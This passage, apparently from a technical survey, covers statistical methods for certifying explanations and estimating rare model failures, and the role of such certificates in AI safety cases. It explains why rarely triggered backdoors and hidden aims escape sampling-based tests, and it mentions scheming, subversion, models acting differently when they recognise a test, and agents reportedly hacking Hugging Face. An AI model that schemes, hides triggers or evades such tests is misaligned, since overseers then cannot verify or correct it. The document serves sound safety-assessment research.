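Importance sampling draws the free features from a different distribution, q, that makes failures more common. It then corrects for this by weighting each failure. If q makes a failing input 1,000 times as likely as the perturbation distribution D does, each occurrence counts as only 1/1,000 of a failure. With F for the set of failing inputs, the estimate from N draws is

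$$\hat p \;=\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{D(z_i)}{q(z_i)}\,\mathbf 1[z_i\in F]$$

On average this equals the true failure probability p, provided q can produce every failing input that D can. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \;=\; \frac1N\left(\sum_{z\in F}\frac{D(z)^2}{q(z)} \;-\; p^2\right)$$

The variance would be zero if q produced only failing inputs, in the same proportions as D. But building that q requires already knowing all the failures, so in practice q is a guess. If the guess gives some failing inputs too little probability, dividing by q makes their terms in the sum very large.

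Suppose the failing inputs form two groups. Group A has probability 10⁻⁷ under D, and group B has probability 10⁻⁵. A tester who knows only about A takes half the draws from A and half from D. Each draw in A then has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. In 1,000 draws, about 500 land in A, which gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁷ with a 95% interval of roughly ±6%. Plain sampling would need about ten billion draws to measure the probability of A this precisely.

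The true failure probability is 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, about 100 times the estimate. In 99.5% of runs, none of the 1,000 draws lands in group B, and the interval doesn't reflect the missed failures because its width depends only on the observed weights. In the remaining runs, a draw lands in B with a weight of 2, which raises the estimate to about 0.002, 200 times too high. Nearly every run is therefore wrong by a factor of 100 or more, even though the estimates average to the true probability over many runs.

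A guaranteed interval must allow for the largest possible weight, which is 2 here, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.086 for 1,000 draws, twice the margin for plain sampling. Targeted sampling therefore helps estimate rarer failures but does not extend the guarantee to them.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't require the tester to know where the failures are. It needs a score s(z) that shows how close an input is to failing, with failure at s ≥ 0. For a classifier, this can be the model's raw score for the strongest competing class minus its raw score for the original class. The method sets a series of levels that rise to 0 and writes the failure probability as a product:

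$$p \;=\; \prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big[s\ge L_k \,\big|\, s\ge L_{k-1}\big], \qquad L_0=-\infty,\; L_K=0$$

If each factor is 0.1, the product of nine factors is 10⁻⁹. Estimating a probability of 0.1 takes few draws, so estimating the nine factors separately is easier than estimating 10⁻⁹ directly.

For example, we might start with 10,000 random inputs and set the first level so that a tenth of them score above it. We keep that tenth, discard the rest, and copy the inputs we kept until there are 10,000 again. Then we change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. A rule for accepting or rejecting the other steps keeps the copies distributed like inputs drawn from D that score above the level. We set the next level so that a tenth of the new scores are above it, and repeat until the level reaches 0.

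If every round produced independent samples, the estimate of 10⁻⁹ would have a standard error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need more than 100 billion draws to match this. With 1,000 steps per copy, splitting takes about 90 million model calls.

The idea goes back to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on particle transmission. The version that sets its levels from the samples is called adaptive multilevel splitting or subset simulation (*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, 2014). Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They redrew inputs within a small region, but the same procedure would work for a sufficient feature set if the steps changed only the free features.

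Their first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, along with 500 properties that a formal verifier could check. The network violated 172 of these properties on at least one input. Splitting found a violation for all 172, while ten billion plain draws missed eight of them. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, and plain sampling took about three minutes. For the more common violations, where plain sampling is reliable, the two methods gave closely matching probabilities.

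The method also worked on image classifiers, including a network with about two million parameters, where it agreed with plain sampling wherever Webb and colleagues could compare them. The number of steps mattered more when failures were rarer, and color photographs needed more steps than handwritten digits. Keeping more than a tenth of the inputs at each level biased the estimates for rare failures.

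Any failing input that splitting finds proves that a violation exists. If splitting finds none, its result is weaker than that of plain sampling, where ten billion draws without a failure establish, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. When no failure exists, splitting would keep raising its level forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. The true probability may still be above that minimum, because the running value is only an estimate.

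Suppose a hidden trigger changes the output only if 40 free yes-or-no features all match a specific pattern, and partial matches don't affect the score. The trigger has a probability of about 10⁻¹² under uniform draws. Raising the level favors inputs that score higher for unrelated reasons, so the 40 features remain as random as they were at the start. The running estimate still falls tenfold per level. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the minimum at about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, so the method could report a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁹ when the true value is about 10⁻¹².

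Splitting also doesn't work if the model returns only a class, because every input that doesn't fail then has the same score. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that an adversary could exploit, and recommend it for failures that arise by chance.

### Adaptive search

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, search a region for the input where an explanation is least accurate. They start with an explanation of one input, such as a linear formula from LIME, and ask how far from that input the explanation stays accurate. Its *fidelity* at a point is 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's output and the formula's. Their algorithm, Ecertify, looks for the largest cube around the input in which fidelity never falls below a threshold such as 0.75.

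Ecertify tests a cube with up to Q queries. If no query reveals a violation, it tries a wider cube, and otherwise it tries a narrower one. It has three strategies for choosing the queries:

- *Uniform* spreads all the queries at random over the region.
- *Uniform incremental* picks a few random centers and queries points near each. It then starts again with twice as many centers and fewer queries around each.
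- *Adaptive incremental* also picks random centers, but after each round it keeps only the half with the lowest fidelity nearby and queries more points around them.

The paper's guarantee concerns the gap between the lowest fidelity found, f̂*, and the true minimum, f*. Let G(v) be the probability that a random query has a fidelity of at most v. A query comes within ε of the true minimum with probability G(f* + ε), so for the uniform strategy

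$$\Pr[\hat f^*-f^*\le\varepsilon] \;=\; 1-\big(1-G(f^*+\varepsilon)\big)^Q \;\ge\; 1-e^{-Q\,G(f^*+\varepsilon)}$$

The bounds for the other two strategies have the same form. They improve if a center is close to the worst point, because queries around that center are more likely to have low fidelity.

G(f* + ε), the probability of landing near the worst point, is unknown. With Q = 10,000, the bound is 99.995% if this probability is one in a thousand but only 1% if it is one in a million. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore estimate G from the fidelities they have sampled and replace f* with either f̂* or the threshold. They call the threshold the conservative choice, but this assumes that fidelity stays above the threshold throughout the cube, which is the claim being tested.

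Suppose fidelity is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 across a cube, except in a pocket with a millionth of the volume, where it is 0.2. In 10,000 uniform queries, the chance of hitting the pocket is 1%. If the queries miss it, f̂* is about 0.8. With ε = 0.1, about half of the sampled fidelities are below f̂* + ε, so the estimated bound is essentially 100%, as it is with the threshold of 0.75. But the true probability that the queries get within 0.1 of the minimum is 1%.

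Dhurandhar and colleagues also offer a formula from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations. It requires only the gap between the two lowest fidelities found, not G. But it assumes that fidelities thin out smoothly toward the minimum, and it holds only in the limit of many queries. In the pocket example, the two lowest fidelities would differ by about 0.00002, and the formula would give a probability of 99.9% for a ten-dimensional cube.

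The zero-failure bound still applies to the uniform strategy. If 10,000 queries reveal no violation, at most 0.03% of the tested region violates the threshold, with 95% confidence. For a statement covering ten tested regions at once, the limit is about 0.053%. This bounds the share of violating points, whereas Ecertify is meant to show that there are none.

In the synthetic experiments, the model sums the d coordinates of the input, and the explanation is 0.75 times that sum. Fidelity therefore falls steadily toward two corners of the cube, and the correct half-width is 1/d. With 10,000 queries per region in 10,000 dimensions, the three strategies produced half-widths between 0.000089 and 0.000094, close to the correct 0.0001. They took 5 to 113 seconds, compared with 73 minutes for a general-purpose optimizer.

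This accuracy more likely comes from Ecertify's rule for narrowing the search than from finding violations near the correct boundary. Even in a cube ten times too wide, a uniform draw in 10,000 dimensions has less than a 10⁻²¹ chance of violating the threshold. After a violation, the rule caps the half-width at the smallest coordinate of the violating point that lies beyond the cube already certified. If the search starts from a half-width of 1, that coordinate is typically around 1/d, which happens to be the correct answer. The cap would also explain why ten queries per region were enough to get 0.012 in 100 dimensions, where the correct value is 0.01. When Dhurandhar and colleagues based the cap on the largest or average coordinate instead, the reported widths were too large in high dimensions.

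They also explained image classifiers and models for credit and heart data. The correct widths were unknown, but the strategies and the optimizer agreed in most cases. On the credit data, reusing LIME explanations within their certified regions saved about 80% of the queries. Explanations of inputs within a region shared 85% of their five most important features with the certified explanation, versus 77% for inputs outside it. The regions are useful for deciding when to reuse an explanation, even though a small pocket of violations could go unnoticed.

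### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on language models small enough to measure the true probabilities. They defined eight distributions of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of code, in which each token is independent of the others. For each distribution, they asked how often the model would rank a particular token as most likely to come next.

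They ran 4.3 billion random inputs through each of three models, with one, two and four layers, to find the true output probabilities. They then selected 256 target tokens per input distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls, so plain sampling would probably not produce any of these outputs.

Two methods use importance sampling. One uses gradients to find which input tokens raise the target's score, then samples those tokens more often at each position. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, favoring those that give the target a high score, so it can find tokens that matter in combination. Both need access to the model's internals, and both can give a positive estimate only if they find an input that produces the target.

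The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need such an input. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. *Quadratic logit decomposition* records the final activations for many random inputs and splits each set into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favors the target. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which yields 4.3 billion artificial combinations from 65,536 inputs. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but the split only ensures they are uncorrelated. The other method is simpler and fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

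Importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same optimal guess for every token. The gradient method did better than the random walk on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because a search can fail where a statistical argument works. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. However, extrapolation can miss a trigger if the part of the network that detects it stays inactive on every sampled input, because the recorded activations then contain no sign of it.

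### A correction from 2026

The ranking depends on how the errors are scored. Wu and Hilton used a loss of 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has these probabilities in real use.

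They reran the comparison on the same models without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Without the adjustment, any method that returns a zero would have an infinite loss under the original loss function, so importance sampling's lead depended on information a real tester would lack.

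Parulekar and Liu also adapted the splitting method of Webb and colleagues to language models. Text is hard to change in small steps, so they take the steps in activation space and score each activation by how far the target token leads every other token. They first fit a probability distribution to activations from random inputs. Gradients of this distribution then guide the steps toward typical activations, while rising score levels push them toward the target.

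When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. A tester who mainly worries about missing a danger might prefer it, but overestimating on one benchmark doesn't guarantee that its estimates will be upper bounds elsewhere.

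The errors of individual estimates are still large, with a spread across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the method and setting. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%.

Activation-space splitting depends on the fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in its tails. Splitting can also reach activations that no text produces. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, and note that nobody has tested the method on large modern models.

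They also describe two other lines of work from 2026. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. Another group, including Hilton, estimates rare outputs of randomly generated networks from the networks' weights, without sampling. This method doesn't need to find a failure by chance, but the results apply to simple random networks, not trained language models.

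### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who can test about 1,000 queries before releasing a model to users who will send many more. A deployed language model usually picks its words partly at random, so even a query it normally refuses has a small probability of getting a harmful answer. They call this the query's *elicitation probability* and forecast the highest elicitation probability among n future queries.

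The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, extreme value theory implies that the highest scores approximately follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

$$\ln\frac1n \;=\; a\,\psi(n)+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the logarithm of p by 0.75. The forecast is about 0.6% (10⁻²·²⁵) for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

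They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another language model wrote 100,000 queries per substance. For most experiments, they measured the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling and judging many full answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, which is 10 to 900 times as many.

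The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets made the forecasts more accurate. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude.

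The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Even an exact estimate of the elicitation probability that one in n queries exceeds would be lower than the worst of n queries about 63% of the time. The forecasts therefore lean toward overstating the risk, which is safer than understating it, but the large errors could still include serious underestimates.

The method works only if the ten worst test queries belong to the same tail as the worst future ones. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes a harmful answer almost certain. There is a 98% chance that a test set of 1,000 queries would not contain the phrase, so the fitted line would not reflect it, but an 83% chance that at least one of 90,000 future queries would.

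The future queries must also come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who learns from each refusal can make effective queries far more common than they were in the test set.

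## What can a statistical certificate support in a safety argument?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted it, and AI developers are starting to do so.

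A safety case starts from a claim, for example that a model will not cause severe harm when a company's own staff use it. Test results, calculations and records serve as evidence. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to support the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones. The case should also address *defeaters*, which are doubts that could overturn the argument. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), it should explain what the developer has done about them or why they are not a concern.

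In a safety argument, a certificate is evidence. If 59 draws leave a loan approval unchanged, the zero-failure bound provides the argument for claiming, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 5%. But no theorem shows that a bank's model meeting this bound is safe to use. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in one published framework, which offers evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

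A safety case can also include an argument that is wrong. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It argued that the model would need to be aware of its situation and as good at stealth as the most skilled humans, and it cited tests in which the model fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) offers counterexamples. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of erroneous orders and losses of more than $460 million, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Neither incident involved stealth, so DeepMind's claim could be false even if the tests were accurate.

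In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes it harder to assess AI models as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

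None of this work appears to use sampled explanation certificates. OpenAI's guidelines concern training, containment and monitoring, and Google DeepMind's case depends heavily on tests of behavior. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into families, including empirical evidence, formal methods and mechanistic evidence. A certificate would belong with the empirical evidence because it is based only on the model's outputs, even if the explanation reads like an account of how the model works.

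### From one explanation to thousands

A safety case must cover a whole system in use, but a certificate covers only one explanation of one output. Suppose the bank explains 10,000 decisions and certifies each explanation separately with Hoeffding's bound at ε = δ = 0.05. Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the guarantee allows up to 500 wrong certificates on average.

The errors may also cluster. To save time, the bank might use one batch of random values for every explanation. The average number of wrong certificates would still be at most 500, but one unlucky batch could make thousands wrong at once.

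If the bank runs each test at δ = 0.05/10,000, the union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are correct, however their errors are related. The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so it rises from 738 to 2,580 per explanation.

| What the 95% confidence covers | δ for one certificate | Draws by Hoeffding | Draws if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each explanation separately | 0.05 | 738 | 59 |
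| All 10,000 explanations together | 0.000005 | 2,580 | 238 |
| Every explanation the bank will ever give (figures for the 10,000th) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4,422 | 418 |

The last row is for a bank that does not know in advance how many explanations it will give. It can test the i-th explanation at δ/(i(i + 1)). These values add up to at most δ however many explanations it gives, so the union bound still works.

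The zero-failure test rejects good sets more often as the number of draws increases. At 238 draws, it rejects a set with a 1% failure probability about 91% of the time.

### Average precision over the inputs in use

Often a safety case needs only a summary, such as how precise the explanations are on average. Let μ be the distribution of inputs that the model meets in use, and S_x the set that the explainer returns for input x. The average precision is

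$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\mathrm{prec}(S_x)\big] \;=\; \Pr_{x\sim\mu,\; z\sim D}\big[\,f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\; z_{S_x}=x_{S_x}\big]$$

The right-hand side describes a single trial. The tester picks a random input from those in use, explains it, redraws its free features once, and checks whether the output stays the same. The probability that it does is exactly the average precision, so 738 trials estimate the average precision to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. Each explanation needs to be tested only once. With a slow explainer, most of the time goes into producing the explanations. Anchors took 513 seconds per explanation on Llama 3, so 738 explanations would take about 105 hours.

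Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, study the same quantity under the name *global sufficiency*, with the free features also following μ. Their estimator does not redraw anything. It takes n inputs from actual use, looks for other inputs in the sample that satisfy each explanation, and counts how many of them get the same output. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but it fails when explanations are so specific that no other input in the sample satisfies them. The estimator scores those explanations as zero. Its mean squared error is at most

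$$\frac{4}{n} \;+\; \Big(\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\, e^{-(n-1)\,q(\pi)}\Big)^2$$

where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive the explanation π and q(π) is the share that satisfy it. The sum in brackets limits the error from the zero scores. With 1,000 inputs, it is negligible if every explanation covers 1% of inputs. If every explanation covers only 0.1%, it is 0.37.

Dasgupta and colleagues show that estimated sufficiency can be far from true sufficiency. Their example is an explainer that highlights every word of a film review. Its true sufficiency is 1, because any review with all the same words gets the same output, but its estimated sufficiency is 0, because no other review in the sample has all those words. Anchors scored 0.61 on the same reviews. That score combines anchors that failed with anchors that no other review in the sample satisfied, so it does not show that anchors fail 39%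 of the time. The estimator works better on tabular data. One anchor for the *adult* census data covered 1,690 test rows, and 1,655 of them (98%) had the same output.

If every input gets a different explanation, it is provably impossible in some cases for a finite sample of inputs to distinguish a perfectly sufficient explainer from one that is right half the time. Redrawing the features that an explanation leaves free avoids this problem by creating new inputs that satisfy the explanation, but the result then depends on the perturbation distribution D.

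Explanations can have a high average precision and still be poor for one group. Suppose explanations have a precision of 1 for 90% of applicants and 0.6 for the other 10%, who are self-employed. The average is 0.96, but the output changes in 40% of draws for self-employed applicants.

An average failure probability rules out frequent failures on many inputs by itself only if it is very low. By Markov's inequality, an average of 0.04 allows up to 40% of inputs to have failure probabilities of 0.1 or more, while an average of 0.001 allows at most 1%. The bank could also estimate the average for each group. For 20 groups, this takes 1,337 trials per group at 95% confidence overall. But the bank has to define the groups before looking at the results, and it can miss a group nobody thought to define.

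### Four claims

A safety case could cite a certificate as evidence for several claims, from a narrow one about a single output to a broad one about the whole model.

An applicant, or an investigator after an incident, might ask which features settled a particular output. A certificate can support the answer that a feature set S settled it, but only if the tester chose S before making the draws or reduced δ to allow for the search. The draws must also be independent and come from the stated distribution, and the tester must query the same version of the model that produced the output. The certificate's support for this answer doesn't depend on who uses the model later.

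The certificate then supports a weaker statement, that at least 95% of draws from D keep the output when these features are fixed. It doesn't show that the features settle the output, because some draws may change it and because the percentage depends on D. In the bank example, having a job had a precision of 0.975 on its own under conditional draws, although the model also required a steady income. The certificate also doesn't show that the output was right, so a model that denies loans for a bad reason can still have a certified explanation.

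**"The explanations are precise on average in this use."** This claim requires test inputs drawn at random from the actual use, explanations made with the same software and settings, and a model and user population that stay the same. Sampling supports this claim better than any other claim about a whole system. A few hundred trials are enough, and nobody has to judge whether an output is harmful, since the test only compares two outputs. The safety case should still report the average for any group known to be at risk. The claim covers only the explanations, so it supports safety indirectly, for example when staff rely on them to catch the model's mistakes.

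**"Harmful output is rare while condition S holds."** For a language model, S might be a fixed system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The free features are then the users' messages. The output only has to be harmless, not identical each time, so the tester replaces f(z) with a judge's verdict on whether the answer is harmful. If 2,995 random messages produce no harmful answer, the probability of harm is at most 0.001 at 95% confidence. If the model picks its words at random, this probability is an average over both the word choices and the messages.

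This claim needs every premise of the previous one. The judge must also be accurate, nobody may choose messages in order to cause harm, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. Someone must show that S holds. If S fails in 1% of uses, and nobody has tested the model without it, the bound for all uses rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. Conditions do fail, and after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely only on sandboxing, which means running a model in an isolated computing environment.

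A certificate can support this claim for ordinary users if the tolerable rate of harm is high enough to test. Testing for very rare failures often requires too many samples. When used this way, the certificate is more a reliability test under a stated condition than an explanation.

**"The model has no hidden trigger or hidden aim."** A certificate cannot support this claim. Clean draws are evidence for it only if triggers are common enough under D to appear in the sample, and anyone who plants a trigger will make it rare. A hidden aim might not depend on a rare input, because the model could behave well whenever misbehaving would not serve that aim.

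OpenAI's plans for investigating hidden aims include other kinds of evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One assessor, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions: that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Another assessor, Goodfire, will analyze the models' internals.

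Sampling could give some support to the claim about internal use, because that claim is about a record of past behavior. If assessors read 2,995 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempt, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the transcripts contain one. But if the record held ten million transcripts, that limit would still allow up to 10,000 transcripts with attempts.

### When the premises fail

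Independent tests are easy to arrange when a program draws the free features, and harder when people or language models write the test inputs. Suppose a tester has 300 prompts and asks a language model to rephrase each one in ten ways. If all ten versions of a prompt always give the same result, the 3,000 tests provide no more information than 300, and the upper bound on the failure probability is 1% instead of 0.1%.

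A certificate also applies only to the function f that was tested, and further training produces a different function. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level of capability. The external reviewers object that the company is working to improve some of the capabilities that would undermine its safety case. They want safety cases to state how long they are valid and what observed behavior would invalidate them. Rerunning an explanation certificate on each new version takes the same work as the original test, so a developer has little reason to reuse an old one.

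The user population can change even if the model stays fixed. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recognizer whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be reasonable in North America but not in Australia. They also divided the *adult* data into two populations with different shares of high earners and measured *consistency*, the chance that two inputs with the same explanation get the same output. Anchors scored highest in one population (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885), so the ranking of explainers changed. A bound on the difference between the two populations would limit the effect of such a change, as it does for an error in the perturbation distribution.

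Neither an average over ordinary users nor a forecast of their worst query bounds the harm from an attacker, because someone who knows a rare trigger can send it every time. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's 2026 guidelines tell developers to track such recognition and set blocking thresholds.

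### Errors by the judge

Claims about harm also inherit the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge misses a share m of harmful outputs. If the true probability of a harmful output is p, the judge flags one with probability (1 − m)p. The draws put a bound ε on that smaller number, so

$$(1-m)\,p \;\le\; \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-m}$$

If the judge misses 20% of harmful outputs, a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.00125. But the 20% is itself an estimate. If the judge misses 20 of 100 harmful outputs in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, which raises the bound to about 0.0014. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is only 90%.

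The miss rate must also apply to the harmful outputs that the model would produce. A judge that catches 80% of blatant examples may catch far fewer subtle ones. If it caught only 10%, the bound would be 0.01.

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, 2,995 draws will produce about 30 false alarms, so the zero-failure test will practically never pass. People then have to review the flagged outputs, and any harmful output they mistakenly clear counts as another miss.

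A judge also needs a definition of harm. The external reviewers found that Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so they had to adopt their own definition of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Few outputs of a language model can meet such a definition by themselves. A judge who reads one answer can only assess whether it could contribute to such an event, which requires a further argument of the kind the reviewers found inadequate.

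### Adding other evidence to the tests

A safety case usually combines test results with other evidence, such as how engineers designed the system. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method described earlier for the nuclear protection system, can combine the two kinds of evidence by assuming the least favorable prior that fits the assessor's beliefs.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general formula for the probability that software will work without failure for its next m uses after k clean tests. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure, from other evidence, that p is at most 10⁻⁵, and have no view about the remaining 10%. The least favorable prior puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the 10% at some larger value y. The answer is then the smallest value, over all choices of y, of

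$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-5})^{k+m} + 0.1\,(1-y)^{k+m}}{0.9\,(1-10^{-5})^{k} + 0.1\,(1-y)^{k}}$$

For 3,000 clean tests and 1,000 future uses, the minimum is 97.9%, at a y of about 0.0003. A much larger y would lower the assessor's confidence less, because software that bad would probably have failed a test, and so would a much smaller y, because the software would rarely fail in the next 1,000 uses. At 0.0003, the software has about a 40% chance of passing all the tests and a 27% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 uses.

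Together, the tests and the assessor's other evidence support a much stronger claim than either does alone. The guaranteed figure would be 89% without the tests, and Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 75% without the other evidence.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. If the same assessor wants to show that p is at most 10⁻⁴, the least favorable prior moves the 10% to just above 10⁻⁴, where 3,000 tests are unlikely to produce a failure. Confidence in that claim therefore rises only from 90% to 92%. An assessor cannot work out the worst prior for one claim in a safety case and reuse it for another.

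Salako and Muhammad mention successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process as possible grounds for beliefs such as the 90%. A neural network has no comparable code to analyze, since its behavior comes from learned weights, so an assessor would have less evidence for such a belief. Testing cannot supply all of the missing evidence. If the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the network contains a planted trigger far too rare for the tests to hit, that probability stays at about 1% after any feasible number of failure-free tests.

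### Refuting, screening and monitoring

Certificates have other uses in a safety case that rely on fewer premises. A single counterexample refutes a claim of exact sufficiency, whatever distribution the counterexample came from, and anyone can check it by running the model again. (If the model's outputs are random, a single change could be chance, so the check needs several runs.)

Refuting a relaxed claim takes more failures. Rejecting the claim that a set's precision is at least 0.95 takes seven failures in 59 draws at 95% confidence.

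Sampling can also screen explanations before people or exact verifiers spend time on them. Checking 10,000 explanations with 59 draws each takes 590,000 queries. This takes about a minute with a classifier that processes 10,000 queries per second, and about 16 hours with a language model that processes ten per second. The screen can pick out explanations that fail often, or precise ones that depend on something the model should ignore, like the word "What" in the "banana" example. It may miss some bad explanations, but every failure it finds is real.

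Comparing two explainers requires weaker evidence than making an absolute claim about either, because some errors in the perturbation distribution will affect both alike if they are tested on the same inputs and draws. In Dasgupta and colleagues' test on film reviews, highlighting the word with the largest coefficient scored 0.71, Anchors scored 0.61, and highlighting the first word of every review scored 0.48. These figures are poor estimates of average precision, but they put the explainers in a plausible order. That order may not hold for another population, as the census data showed.

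A developer could also repeat a fixed test to monitor a model over time. If an explanation's failure probability rises from 1% to 5% after an update, the expected number of failures in 738 draws rises from about 7 to about 37, a change the test would easily detect. A year of weekly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce two or three false alarms on average, so the developer should set a lower false-alarm rate for each test.

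Monitoring fits what safety engineers expect of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on tests at the point of deployment. They write that in aerospace, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test planes not crashing is only part of the argument. A test that developers repeat during training and after release would be more useful in such a case than a single certificate on the day of release, though it would not replace the engineering decisions. Developers could also specify a test result that would invalidate the safety case, which would provide the warning sign that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case asked for.

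Explanations may also help the people who have to approve a system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because AI can now write documents that look coherent and people have less time to scrutinize them. They propose that decision makers show they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise what they rely on. The study in which students used anchors to predict a model's outputs measured one of these abilities.

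Barrett and colleagues accept that understanding depends on simplifications, which they call "felicitous falsehoods", as long as these are true enough for the decision at hand. The two-condition explanation of a loan approval is one such simplification, since it is false for 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions. A certificate can put an upper limit on that percentage. Sampling cannot determine whether 2% is small enough, because that depends on the decision.

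### How exact proofs compare

An exact proof that a set is sufficient removes several premises, but it leaves others in place.

| Premise | Sampled certificate | Exact proof |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed features keep their values in use | Needed | Needed |
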